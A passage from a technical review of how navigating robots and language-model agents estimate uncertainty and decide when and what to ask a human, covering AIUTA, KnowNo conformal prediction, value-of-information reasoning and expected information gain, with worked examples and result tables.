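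4. GPT-4o rewrites the description and leaves out the details that LLaVA was unsure of.
5. GPT-4o compares the new description with everything the owner has said about the target, and gives a match score from 0 to 10.

If the score is below 5, the robot moves on without asking. If it is 7 or more, the robot stops and declares success. Otherwise, it asks the owner a question, adds the reply to its facts about the target and compares again, for up to four rounds. The prompt reserves −1 for when AIUTA has no information about the target. The published algorithm, taken literally, would skip the first chair, because −1 is below 5. The real system does ask, so its code presumably treats this case separately.

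The closed questions in step 3 make uncertainty easy to calculate. A model can word an open answer in countless ways, but here it chooses among three. AIUTA computes the entropy of their probabilities and divides by log 3, the highest value that three answers can reach:

*u* = *H* / log 3

The result lies between 0 and 1, and AIUTA counts an answer as certain if *u* is at most 0.75. For example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, *H* is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802. Dividing by log 3 (1.099) gives 0.73. The table shows this case and three others.

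| Yes | No | I don't know | *u* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.73 | Certain |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 | Uncertain |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | Certain |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Certain |

The last two rows show weaknesses in the rule. An even split between "yes" and "no" is as uncertain as a yes-or-no answer can be, yet it counts as certain because the scale allows for three answers. A confident "I don't know" also counts as certain because its entropy is low. When Taioli and colleagues tested the measure on its own, their program answered every "certain" case with the likelier of "yes" and "no", which turns a confident "I don't know" into a guess. In AIUTA itself, GPT-4o receives the answer "I don't know" labelled "certain" and is instructed to leave out only the details labelled uncertain. A safer rule would treat "I don't know" as uncertain whatever its entropy,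 and would also check the gap between "yes" and "no".

### How well AIUTA works

The table gives success rates on the three parts of the CoIN test collection. The first uses object categories from the rival navigators' training data, the second uses synonyms for such categories, and the third uses new categories. A program with access to a picture of the target answered AIUTA's questions, and the success rate was the same in a small trial where people answered instead.

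| | Known categories | Synonyms | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM alone | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VLFM with AIUTA | 7.42% | 14.38% | 6.67% |
| Best of three trained navigators | 8.78% | 15.88% | 4.58% |
| AIUTA's questions per successful episode | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.13 |

AIUTA asked few questions and beat all the trained navigators on new categories, although it failed in most episodes. The comparison with VLFM may overstate how much the questions helped. VLFM rarely stopped close enough to any object of the right category. It stopped at a distractor in 3.37%, 0.84% and 4.58% of episodes, and would still have trailed AIUTA if all of those had been successes. Choosing the right object among several therefore can't explain the whole gain. AIUTA also rejects false detections and keeps searching after a poor match, but Taioli and colleagues didn't test a version with those checks and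 no questions.

They did test AIUTA with parts removed, on a separate set of episodes.

| Self-questioning | Skips poor matches without asking | Success rate | Questions per successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9.21% | 3.57 |
| No | Yes | 8.55% | 2.69 |
| Yes | No | 9.87% | 4.60 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.47% | 1.68 |

Neither part helped much alone, but together they raised success by more than five percentage points and cut the number of questions by more than half. This is probably because an accurate description saves questions only if the robot is allowed to walk past a chair that doesn't match, and skipping chairs is risky if the description is unreliable. The percentages match 14, 13, 15 and 22 successes in 152 episodes. If there were 152 episodes, the improvement is eight extra successes, and it might be rather different in another set of houses.

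The self-questioning steps also took about 26 seconds in total on a desktop graphics card, which would add up if the agent repeated them for each of six chairs in a house.

To test the entropy measure by itself, Taioli and colleagues collected 502 questions about 102 images from navigation, and three people answered each one. A method earned up to one point for a correct answer, depending on how many of the three people agreed with it, lost a point for a wrong answer and got zero for declining. As a percentage of the maximum, normalized entropy scored 21.12, the next-best method 20.45, and always giving the likeliest answer 15.94. Entropy's lead over the next-best method equals about three and a half correct answers in 502, too little to show that it is the better measure. But declining to answer when in doubt seems worthwhile, since both methods clearly beat always answering. Entropy's score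 also fell less when the threshold for declining was slightly off, which makes it easier to set up.

### When the model is sure and wrong

AIUTA uses entropy to choose which details stay in the description, and the match score to choose whether to ask. Suppose the owner has said that the chair is wooden, and the robot is looking at it. LLaVA misclassifies the wood as metal and gives that answer a probability of 0.95. The entropy is low, so "metal" stays in the description. Because "metal" conflicts with "wooden", GPT-4o gives a match score below 5, and the robot walks past the right chair without asking anything.

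Such misreadings are common, at least in small models. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) tested three vision-language models on 3,597 yes-or-no questions about properties that the pictured objects didn't have. The models wrongly said "yes" to 32–47% of the questions about colour, 26–33% of those about an object's state and 16–26% of those about material. Some words were much harder than others. One model wrongly said "yes" to 44% of the questions about rubber and 42% of those about paper.

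Most of the errors seem to arise in how the models process the picture. A popular alternative explanation is that models answer from habit. Having read about many leather jackets, a model says "leather" whatever the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking the same questions with a plain grey image. The answers hardly predicted the errors, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.18, so habit can't be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues also report a strong correlation, 0.76 to 0.84, between the errors and how far the model leaned towards "yes" when given the real picture, but this is true almost by definition, because the lean determines the answer.

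Entropy may give no warning when the model misreads a picture, because the model computes its probabilities after interpreting the picture. If the interpretation is wrong, the probability can be concentrated on the wrong word. When Zhang and colleagues let one model decline doubtful questions about material, it declined 14.2% of them, but its rate of false "yes" answers fell only from 15.7% to 10.2%. Larger models may misread fewer pictures, but any measure based on the final probabilities has the same weakness. To catch a confident mistake, the robot needs new information, such as another view of the chair or the owner's opinion of a photograph.

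### Detecting a vague instruction

The robot can also check the instruction for missing information. Abraham and colleagues tested the instruction "Go into the room with the French doors" in a house where the navigator could see two such rooms. With two other methods, the navigator confidently chose the nearer room, which was wrong. With Abraham and colleagues' detector, it asked for help twice and reached the goal.

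The detector is a small network added to an existing navigator, which stays unchanged. It takes as input the instruction, the path so far and the navigator's intended next move, and it learns to match words to parts of the path. It then labels the move certain or uncertain. If the move is uncertain, an oracle supplies the best move.

Nobody had marked the points where a person would have needed help, so Abraham and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first labels a step uncertain if the navigator was about to leave the correct route. The second uses routes that have both a detailed and a short instruction, and labels a step uncertain if the instruction the navigator received leaves out the detailed version's description of that step. They trained the detectors on about 2,000 routes, half with short instructions, and tested them in new houses. The table shows the results with DUET, another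 existing navigator, including those for the entropy-based detector and one that used conformal prediction.

| Detector | Wrong moves caught | Requests made before a wrong move | Detailed instructions with a request | Short instructions with a request | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on entropy | 15.3% | 47.2% | 64% | 65% | 55.9% |
| Trained on wrong moves | 14.6% | 62.5% | 30% | 42% | 57.9% |
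| Trained on missing text | 39.1% | 37.6% | 26% | 79% | 75.2% |
| Conformal prediction | 99.0% | 36.5% | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |

Without help, DUET's SPL was 54.5% with detailed instructions and 47.4% with short ones.

The detector trained on missing text triggered requests for help in 79% of the episodes with a short instruction and 26% of those with a detailed one, whereas the entropy detector did not distinguish between the two.

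The detector trained on missing text was poor at detecting wrong moves. It missed six in ten of them, and more than six in ten of its requests came when DUET was about to move correctly. It does almost perfectly by the main standard that Abraham and colleagues used, which is how close the first two columns are to each other, but both of its values are low. The conformal detector asked at almost every step, so its 36.5% is roughly the share of moves that DUET gets wrong. At 37.6%, the detector trained on missing text did hardly better than randomly timed requests would have. Its higher SPL may come largely from the number of correct moves that the oracle supplied. A comparison with the same number of randomly timed requests would have shown whether it does.

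### Recognising a question that has no answer yet

A detector that separates short from detailed instructions may have learned only to detect length. The same problem appeared in a test of *embodied question answering*, in which a robot explores a house or reviews what it has seen, then answers a question such as "Is the bathroom floor wet?" Standard tests assume that every question has an answer. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined when a robot should decline to answer, or *abstain*. Fifty people wrote 500 questions after watching videos of homes, and the study found that 32.4% of the questions were unanswerable as written.

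They then built a benchmark, AbstainEQA, with 1,636 such questions and the same number of answerable ones. The table gives an example of each of its five types and shows how often people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, correctly abstained.

| Why the robot should abstain | Example | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit | "What is on the white cabinet?" (there are several) | 4.4% | 88.6% |
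| The robot can't see the answer | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| It would have to touch something | "What is inside the box?" | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question assumes something false | "What material is the teddy bear?" (there isn't one) | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting beautiful?" | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All types | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

The type in the first row is another form of the chair problem, and all the models did badly on it. The highest score was 10.6%, from a much smaller model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

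Ambiguous questions also made a robot search less well. Wu and colleagues gave a navigating system clear and ambiguous versions of 184 questions, with the same target object in both. With the ambiguous versions, its success rate in reaching the target fell from 77.2% to 61.4%, and it processed 43% more images on the way. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a robot that checks the wrong pillow fails even if the question didn't say which pillow to check.

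Simple remedies mostly changed how often the models abstained rather than how well they chose when to abstain. Prompting one model to consider abstaining raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the model also declined many more answerable ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 60.0% to 59.1%. Longer reasoning didn't help either, and with a 32-billion-parameter model it reduced correct abstentions from 31.3% to 21.7%.

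Fine-tuning raised correct abstentions from 26.9% to 83.3%, but the model did not need the images to achieve this. When Wu and colleagues replaced the images with random ones, the figure stayed at 83.3%, and a small language model that saw only the text reached 86.1%. The fine-tuned model had learned that certain words, such as "who", usually occur in unanswerable questions.

Abraham and colleagues' detector receives the robot's path, but they didn't test it with the text alone. "Find the chair" is a complete instruction in a house with one chair but a vague one in a house with six, so a fair test would give a detector the same words in both houses.

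## Deciding when a question is worth its cost

Once the robot has estimated its uncertainty, it must still decide whether to interrupt its owner. An interruption takes the owner's time and attention, so it is justified only if the likely improvement in the outcome outweighs that burden. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this in the 1960s, and researchers have recently applied their method to agents built on language models.

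### The value of an answer

Suppose the robot has narrowed its search to three chairs, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the one its owner means. Stopping at the right chair earns 10 points and stopping at a wrong one earns none. If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is chair A, with an expected score of 6 points.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the general rule. Let *b* stand for the robot's current probabilities and *V*(*b*) for the expected outcome of its best choice given those probabilities. A question *q* may receive any of several answers *y*, and each answer would change the probabilities to *b*ᵧ. The value of the question is

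VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) · *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

The sum averages the expected outcome given each answer over the answers the robot might get. The robot should ask if VoI(*q*) is greater than the cost of asking, *c*.

If the helper is always right, the robot always reaches the right chair, and the expected outcome rises from 6 to 10. The question is therefore worth 4, so the robot should ask if the penalty for interrupting is less than 4.

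Now suppose the helper names the correct chair 80% of the time and each of the two wrong chairs 10% of the time. The table gives the probability of each combination of answer and correct chair.

| Helper names | A is right | B is right | C is right | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.01 | A |
| B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.01 | B |
| C | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 | C |

The robot does best by following the helper every time. It is then right with probability 0.48 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.80, which gives an expected outcome of 8. The question is worth 2, half of what it would be worth with a perfect helper.

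If the starting probabilities are instead 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 and the helper is the same, the robot should choose A whatever the helper says. If the helper names B, the combined probability is 0.09 for A and 0.056 for B, so A is still the better choice. The same is true if the helper names C. The question is therefore worth nothing, even though the robot has a one in ten chance of being wrong and the answer would lower the entropy of its probabilities by about a third on average. A rule such as "ask below 95% confidence" would make the robot interrupt its owner for an answer that should not change its choice.

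The value of a question depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Suppose the owner wants the chair thrown out, and throwing out a wrong one loses 50 points. The robot can also decline, for 0 points. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, throwing out A without asking has an expected outcome of 9 − 5 = 4. If the robot asks the 80% helper, then throws out A only when the helper names it and declines otherwise, the expected outcome is 6.7. The question is now worth 2.7 points, whereas it was worth nothing when the robot only had to stop beside a chair.

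An answer can also change what the robot is permitted to do. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes permission in its version of the calculation. If the robot needs the owner's consent to enter the study, asking for it may be valuable even when the robot already knows where the chair is.

The calculation shows when a simple confidence threshold is correct. With a perfect helper, a right choice worth *R* and a wrong one worth nothing, a robot whose best guess has probability *p* gains *R*(1 − *p*) by asking. It should therefore ask whenever

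*p* < 1 − *c*/*R*

With *R* = 10 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 90%. If the right chair is worth only 2, the threshold falls to 50%. A builder who fixes the threshold at one number therefore assumes a particular ratio of *c* to *R* and that the helper is reliable.

### Looking again

Instead of asking, the robot can take another look. The same formula applies, with the new view replacing the person's answer and the time spent looking replacing the interruption. The robot should compare the expected outcomes of acting now, looking first, and asking first, after subtracting a penalty for the time or the interruption.

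Suppose the owner has described a chair with a green cushion, and the robot is unsure which of three chairs is meant because its picture is dim. A closer look would identify the right one 80% of the time, so it is worth 2 points, minus half a point for the walk. Asking a helper who is always right is worth 4 points, minus a penalty for the interruption. If the penalty is 1 point, asking gains 3 points and looking gains 1.5, so the robot should ask. If the owner is in a meeting and the penalty is 3 points, asking gains only 1 point, so the robot should look.

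When the robot is unsure which chair the owner means, looking around doesn't help, however little effort it takes. The robot therefore needs to determine why it is unsure as well as how unsure it is.

Cao and colleagues build a rough version of this choice into their navigator with fixed thresholds. Like AIUTA, the navigator rejects objects that match the target's description poorly and accepts those that match it well. For objects in between, it looks again or asks a yes-or-no question, and it asks only when the object is close and has stayed stable over several camera frames. Otherwise, it could ask about the right washing machine too early, get a "no", and rule it out, because the oracle answers "yes" only if the target is in view and within 3 m.

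### Estimating the value with a language model

In the chair example, the probabilities and payoffs are given, but a real agent has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues have a language model list the user's possible intentions and give each a probability. The model then predicts how the user would answer each candidate question under each intention, and re-estimates the probabilities after each predicted answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value minus cost, and acts when no question's value exceeds its cost.

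Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping, none of which involves moving through a place. In one game, the agent had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or diagnose a disease, worth 10. The table shows the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each cost, it compares the value calculation with the best of several simpler rules, which they tuned separately for that cost.

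| Cost per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Value calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best of the simpler rules changed as the cost rose, so a builder who tuned a threshold at one cost would have had to retune it at another. The value calculation needed no tuning and beat the simpler rules at the three lower costs, but at the highest cost it lost and scored below zero. An agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the negative score suggests that the model overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably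 accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, REVOIR, on a task closer to household robotics. In a text simulation, an agent prepared meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. An agent trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR, which suggests that many of its questions didn't help.

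In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with an agent that kept asking until its entropy was low enough. Their answers were about equally good when the first answer was final, but REVOIR needed fewer questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Giving ordinary models more time to reason didn't produce the same judgement, and with more than a little reasoning they asked very few questions.

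Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the user correct a wrong answer, so the agent can learn without asking. A robot could walk to chair A and wait to hear "not that one". The owner does nothing if the guess is right, and correcting a wrong guess takes about as much effort as answering a question. With a smaller model, REVOIR was the only method tested that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were allowed. Standard navigation tests don't allow corrections because the episode ends when the navigator stops, so they may make questions look more necessary than they would be in a house where the owner can call out. A correction would come too late, though, if the robot had already thrown away the wrong chair.

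Both methods consider only one question at a time, so they can give up on asking too early. Suppose the robot's probabilities are again 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. One answer from a helper who is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, but answers from two such helpers, given independently, are worth about 0.46 points together because the robot should switch to B if both name B. An agent that evaluates each question separately would never ask the first one.

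### KnowNo and conformal prediction

The value calculation goes wrong when the model's probabilities are wrong. Conformal prediction can work with inaccurate probabilities because it uses solved cases to estimate how far to trust them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to robots that plan with language models. The paper's system, KnowNo, was designed for robots that handle objects. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one.

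KnowNo decides whether to ask as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks one of the five by its letter. The probabilities it gives to the letters become the scores of the options. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities.
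3. The program discards every option whose score is below a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The cut-off comes from a calibration set, a collection of cases for which the builder already knows the right option. For each case, the program computes an error of 1 minus the score that the model gave to the right option. With *N* cases and an acceptable error rate of ε, it sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes number

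*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 cases and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the three largest errors are 0.72, 0.85 and 0.96. The 18th smallest is 0.85, so the program keeps every option that scores at least 0.15.

If the probabilities for chairs A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A and B remain candidates, so the robot asks. If they are 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, only A remains, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

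The program uses the 18th error because this limits the chance of discarding the right option to 10%. If a new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the cases are ranked from smallest error to largest. The program discards the right option only if the new case comes 19th or 20th, which happens 2 times in 20. This holds however poor the model's scores are. A bad model gives the right option low scores in the calibration set, which lowers the cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. A builder with fewer than nine cases can't promise a 10% error rate this way, because *k* would be larger than the number of cases.

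### What KnowNo guarantees

The promised 90% is an average over cases. If four in five instructions were clear, a robot could meet it by getting all of the clear ones right and only half of the ambiguous ones. Someone with six chairs who told it to go to "the chair" would still see it fail half the time.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. An unlucky set of 19 cases can produce a cut-off that is too strict, and about one set in twelve would keep the right option in less than 80% of new cases. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a slightly stricter error rate so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets a builder might draw.

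New cases must resemble the calibration cases. If the builder collected those in small flats, the guarantee doesn't extend to an office block. The person must also answer correctly. If the robot asks in half of its cases and the person is right 80% of the time, wrong answers could lower its success rate by up to ten percentage points. Finally, the robot must perceive the objects correctly and carry out the chosen step, because the cut-off doesn't account for errors in either.

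The helper's reliability and the penalty for a mistake affect the calculation only through the error rate that the builder chooses. With a cut-off of 0.15, the robot would throw out chair A at 90% confidence without asking, although the question is worth 2.7 points. With a cut-off of 0.05, chair B would also remain an option, and the robot would ask the 80% helper even when it only had to stop beside any chair and the answer was worthless.

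Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2 language model. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options in order of score until the scores add up to a set level. They adjusted the simpler rule to choose correct plans as often as KnowNo did, so that they could compare how many questions each method required.

| | Sorting toy food, 50 trials | Tidying an office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
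| Target for correct plans | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans, KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed, KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks completed, no help | 38% | 51% |
| How often KnowNo asked | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| How often the simpler rule asked | 72% of steps | 81% of tasks |

KnowNo met its targets and asked less often than the simpler rule. But it still asked in 92% of the food-sorting trials, so a person had to stay nearby almost all the time. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, and ordinary requests would presumably need fewer questions. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because some failures fell outside the guarantee. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, also reached the planning target in the kitchen, but only by asking in 86% of cases.

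### Exploring until one answer is left

A robot can also use the remaining options to decide when to stop looking. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) applies this to embodied question answering. The robot receives a question, such as where the owner left a black suitcase, with up to four possible answers. It then explores, without asking a person anything, until only one answer remains.

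Each time the robot stops to take a picture, a vision-language model gives a probability *f*ᵧ to each answer *y*, and a relevance *Rel* between 0 and 1 for how useful the view is. The score of an answer is

*Rel* · (*f*ᵧ − 1)

Suppose the model gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.05. If the robot is looking at a blank wall with a relevance of 0.05, the score is about −0.05, close to the maximum of 0, and "bedroom" remains a possible answer. If the robot can see the suitcase and the view has a relevance of 0.9, the score is about −0.86 and "bedroom" may fall below the cut-off, which would eliminate it permanently. An irrelevant view therefore eliminates almost no answers, however confident the model is.

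The researchers set the cut-off with 300 questions and tested it on 200 others. The robot used about 71% of its allowed steps to answer 58% of the questions correctly. A robot that stopped at a fixed level of relevance needed about 85% of its steps to do the same. Stopping at a fixed level of entropy worked much worse, because the model often answered confidently while looking at an empty wall, so the robot stopped too soon.

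More exploration raised the success rate only to about 60%. In most of the remaining errors, the model misread a view that showed the right object. In one physical trial, the robot saw a sign with a "2" by the lifts and still named the wrong floor. Looking longer doesn't help much with such mistakes, so a robot that could ask for help would do well to send the picture to a person.

Some systems still use fixed thresholds for the same purpose. In *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025), a robot explores until its model's confidence passes a preset level.

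### Conformal sets on a whole route

A route is harder to calibrate than a single choice because it consists of many choices, and each one affects what the navigator sees next. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) shows why the steps of practice routes can't be treated as separate calibration cases. The steps of one route aren't independent, so the ranking argument no longer applies. Even if it did, a 90% guarantee at each step would be much weaker for the whole route. Over six independent steps, the right move would be kept every time in only 53% of cases.

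Most steps are also easy, which makes the cut-off too strict for the hard ones. Feliren and colleagues calibrated the route-following model DUET step by step in houses from its training set, then tested it in new houses. The target was to keep the right move at 70% of steps, but the cut-off kept it at only 60.8%. On average it kept just one move per step, so a robot that used the remaining moves to decide when to ask would almost never have asked.

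They fix this by calibrating on whole routes, using only the worst error at any step of each practice route. They also divide each error by 2 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the navigator assigns to its top-ranked move, so that more moves are kept as candidates when the navigator is less confident. If new routes resemble the practice routes, the right move is kept at every step on the promised share of routes. KnowNo handles tasks with several steps in much the same way.

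The whole-route guarantee held closely when Feliren and colleagues drew the practice and test routes from the same pool. When they calibrated in familiar houses and tested in new ones, as would happen with a robot delivered to a customer's home, the guarantee failed for five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The average over steps stayed above its target, at 96.5% for DUET with a target of 90%, but the method left an average of 6.7 possible moves per step, compared with 2.6 under step-by-step calibration.

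KnowNo asks for help whenever more than one option is left. So many moves were left that this rule would produce constant questions, so Feliren and colleagues let DUET ask only when the number of remaining moves exceeded a limit. A simulated helper then made the correct move for DUET.

| When DUET asks | How often it asks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves survive | 6.4% | 76.9% |
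| More than 8 survive | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 survives | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Success rises more slowly as the agent asks more often. Lowering the limit to 15 added 0.89 points of success for each extra percentage point of asking. Lowering it from 15 to 8 added 0.55, and lowering it further added only 0.21. A builder who can decide how much improvement justifies a question should lower the limit until the next gain falls short of that amount. The table doesn't show that set size is a good guide to when to ask, since Feliren and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of questions at random moments. The guarantee doesn't cover these assisted routes either, because each intervention leads the navigator to places it wouldn't otherwise have reached.

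Other navigators respond to uncertainty without involving a person. In *CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a small language model judges whether the target is likely to be near an object the robot has seen, such as a bed near a sofa. If both "yes" and "no" pass the cut-off, the model reasons at length before it answers. It did so for only 12.4% of queries and kept most of the benefit of always reasoning at length. *CLASH* (2025) uses conformal prediction to divide route following between a small model and a large one.

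The navigator of Chen and colleagues searches thoroughly, turning back when no move scores above its cut-off, but it travels farther as a result. They prove that it reaches the goal at the promised rate if some sequence of its available moves leads there, it carries out its moves reliably, and it has enough steps to try every move that scores above the cut-off. In simulation, it succeeded in 86.0% of episodes and travelled 29.2 m on average, while STRIVE, a navigator without the guarantee, succeeded in 82.5% and travelled 17.6 m. In a large building, asking one question about the right room could save much of that extra distance.

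### Thresholds, budgets and conformal sets

The rules differ mainly in what the builder has to supply.

| Rule | What the builder supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A level of confidence or entropy | Needs new tuning when the model, the stakes or the cost of asking changes |
| Question budget | A maximum number of questions | Doesn't indicate which moments deserve a question |
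| Conformal set | An error rate and a set of solved cases | Fails in unfamiliar places or with an unreliable helper |
| Value of the question | A worth for each outcome and a cost per question | Depends on accurate probabilities |

A conformal cut-off differs from other fixed thresholds in that the builder derives it from past errors and can say what error rate to expect as long as conditions stay the same. It is the natural choice when someone has specified an error rate, for instance in a contract, and there are enough solved cases from the building where the robot will work. Feliren and colleagues' results suggest collecting new cases after each move to a new building.

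A budget protects the helper from a robot that asks too much, which none of the other rules does by itself. But it gives the robot no reason to hold back until its questions run out, and then the robot can't ask at all. Nguyen and colleagues' navigator did badly when it used its whole budget at the start. With a budget, the robot has to weigh each question against a better one it could ask later. A robot with one question left shouldn't use it at a junction it's unsure about if it expects to have to choose between three similar chairs in the study.

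The value calculation is the only one of the four methods that directly includes both the stakes and the helper's reliability, so it suits a robot whose tasks vary in how much is at risk, from finding a chair to throwing one out. Its weakness is also the easiest to check before deployment, because the builder can run the robot on solved cases and measure its calibration. If answers help less than the robot predicted, the builder can raise the assumed penalty for asking.

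## Choosing what to ask

A robot can have a good reason to interrupt its owner and still ask a useless question. "Is it a chair?" and "Which room is it in?" take about the same effort to answer, but only the second answer would give the robot new information. The value calculation could rank the two questions, but it needs a score for every possible outcome. Many researchers use a simpler measure that considers only how much the answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty.

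### Expected information gain

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the amount by which it lowers entropy, averaged over the possible answers:

EIG(*q*) = *H*(*S*) − Σ *p*(*a*) · *H*(*S* | *a*)

Here *S* is what the robot is trying to determine, such as which chair its owner means. The probability of answer *a* is *p*(*a*), and *H*(*S* | *a*) is the entropy that remains after that answer. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

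Six equally likely chairs have an entropy of 2.58 bits. Suppose the robot asks which room the chair is in. "The study" or "the bedroom" leaves one chair, or 0 bits, while "the dining room" leaves four chairs, or 2 bits. The probability of "the dining room" is 4/6, so 1.33 bits remain on average and the question removes 1.25 bits. The table compares this question with others, assuming that three of the six chairs have a cushion.

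| Question | How the answers divide the chairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it a chair?" | 6 and 0 | 0 bits |
| "Is it the one in the bedroom?" | 1 and 5 | 0.65 bits |
| "Is it at the dining table?" | 4 and 2 | 0.92 bits |
| "Does it have a cushion?" | 3 and 3 | 1 bit |
| "Which room is it in?" | 4, 1 and 1 | 1.25 bits |

A yes-or-no question can gain at most one bit, and only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

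Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use an equivalent formula that exposes another kind of bad question:

EIG(*q*) = *H*(*A*) − Σ *p*(*s*) · *H*(*A* | *s*)

*H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and the sum is the uncertainty that would remain if the program already knew the target. Their example, with invented numbers, is a program that has to guess a famous person. Whether the person is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the program knew the name, so the program would gain 0.80 bits by asking. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but knowing the name hardly helps to predict the answer, so 0.88 would remain and the program would gain only 0.01 bits. Asking "Is it comfortable?" would be a similar mistake for the robot, which can't tell from a picture of a chair what the owner would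 reply.

As Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out, EIG ignores both the reward for the task and the cost of asking, so it can favour a question whose answer wouldn't change what the robot does. It can also miss useful questions. Once a robot knows that its target is the chair in the study, asking for directions there has an EIG of zero unless *S* also covers the layout of the house.

### Estimating the gain in an unfamiliar house

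The calculation for the six chairs was easy because the example listed them. A robot that has just entered a house doesn't know how many chairs there are, where they are or what they look like. It would also need the probability of every reply its owner might give about each chair, for every question it could ask. Researchers therefore estimate the gain for a narrower problem.

A robot can choose its questions by considering only places it has already seen. *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues) proposed choosing a robot's clarifying questions by the information they provide. *Information-Theoretic Dialog to Improve Spatial-Semantic Representations* (Hemachandra and Walter) later applied a similar idea to a robotic wheelchair on a guided tour. When the guide made a vague remark such as "the lounge is down the hallway", the robot looked for the yes-or-no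 question that would best narrow down which area the guide meant. In one trial, five questions raised the probability of one area from 14% to 99%. The calculation covered only explored areas, so it couldn't measure what an answer would reveal about the rest of the building.

Choudhury and colleagues instead have a language model propose samples of possible targets and questions. The program discards any target that contradicts an earlier answer, estimates how much information each question would give about the remaining targets, and asks the question with the highest estimate. In games of Twenty Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask questions. But the method relies on the model to propose possible targets, and while a language model can name many famous people, it can't list the chairs in a stranger's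 house.

### Prices from human navigation texts

Zhao and colleagues replace the calculation with fixed estimates of how informative each type of question usually is. They took 3,677 texts from each of their five collections, so that the largest wouldn't dominate, and gave all 18,385 to a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model marked 17 kinds of cue, such as a colour, a room name or a turn, and had to identify the words that supported each one. It also rated each cue's importance from 0 to 1, rated how much the cue would reduce uncertainty (low, medium or high), and ranked the cues within each text.

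These labels give each cue a utility:

*U* = λ₁*s* + λ₂*h* + λ₃*r*

Here *s* is the cue's average importance, *h* is the share of its mentions rated "high", *r* is the share of texts in which it ranked first, and the λs are weights. Zhao and colleagues sorted the cues into four types of question, averaged the utilities within each type, and rescaled the averages into prices, so more informative questions have higher prices.

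| Question | Price | What the oracle may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.182 | What the target looks like, but not its room |
| Region | 0.162 | The room or area, but not the target's looks |
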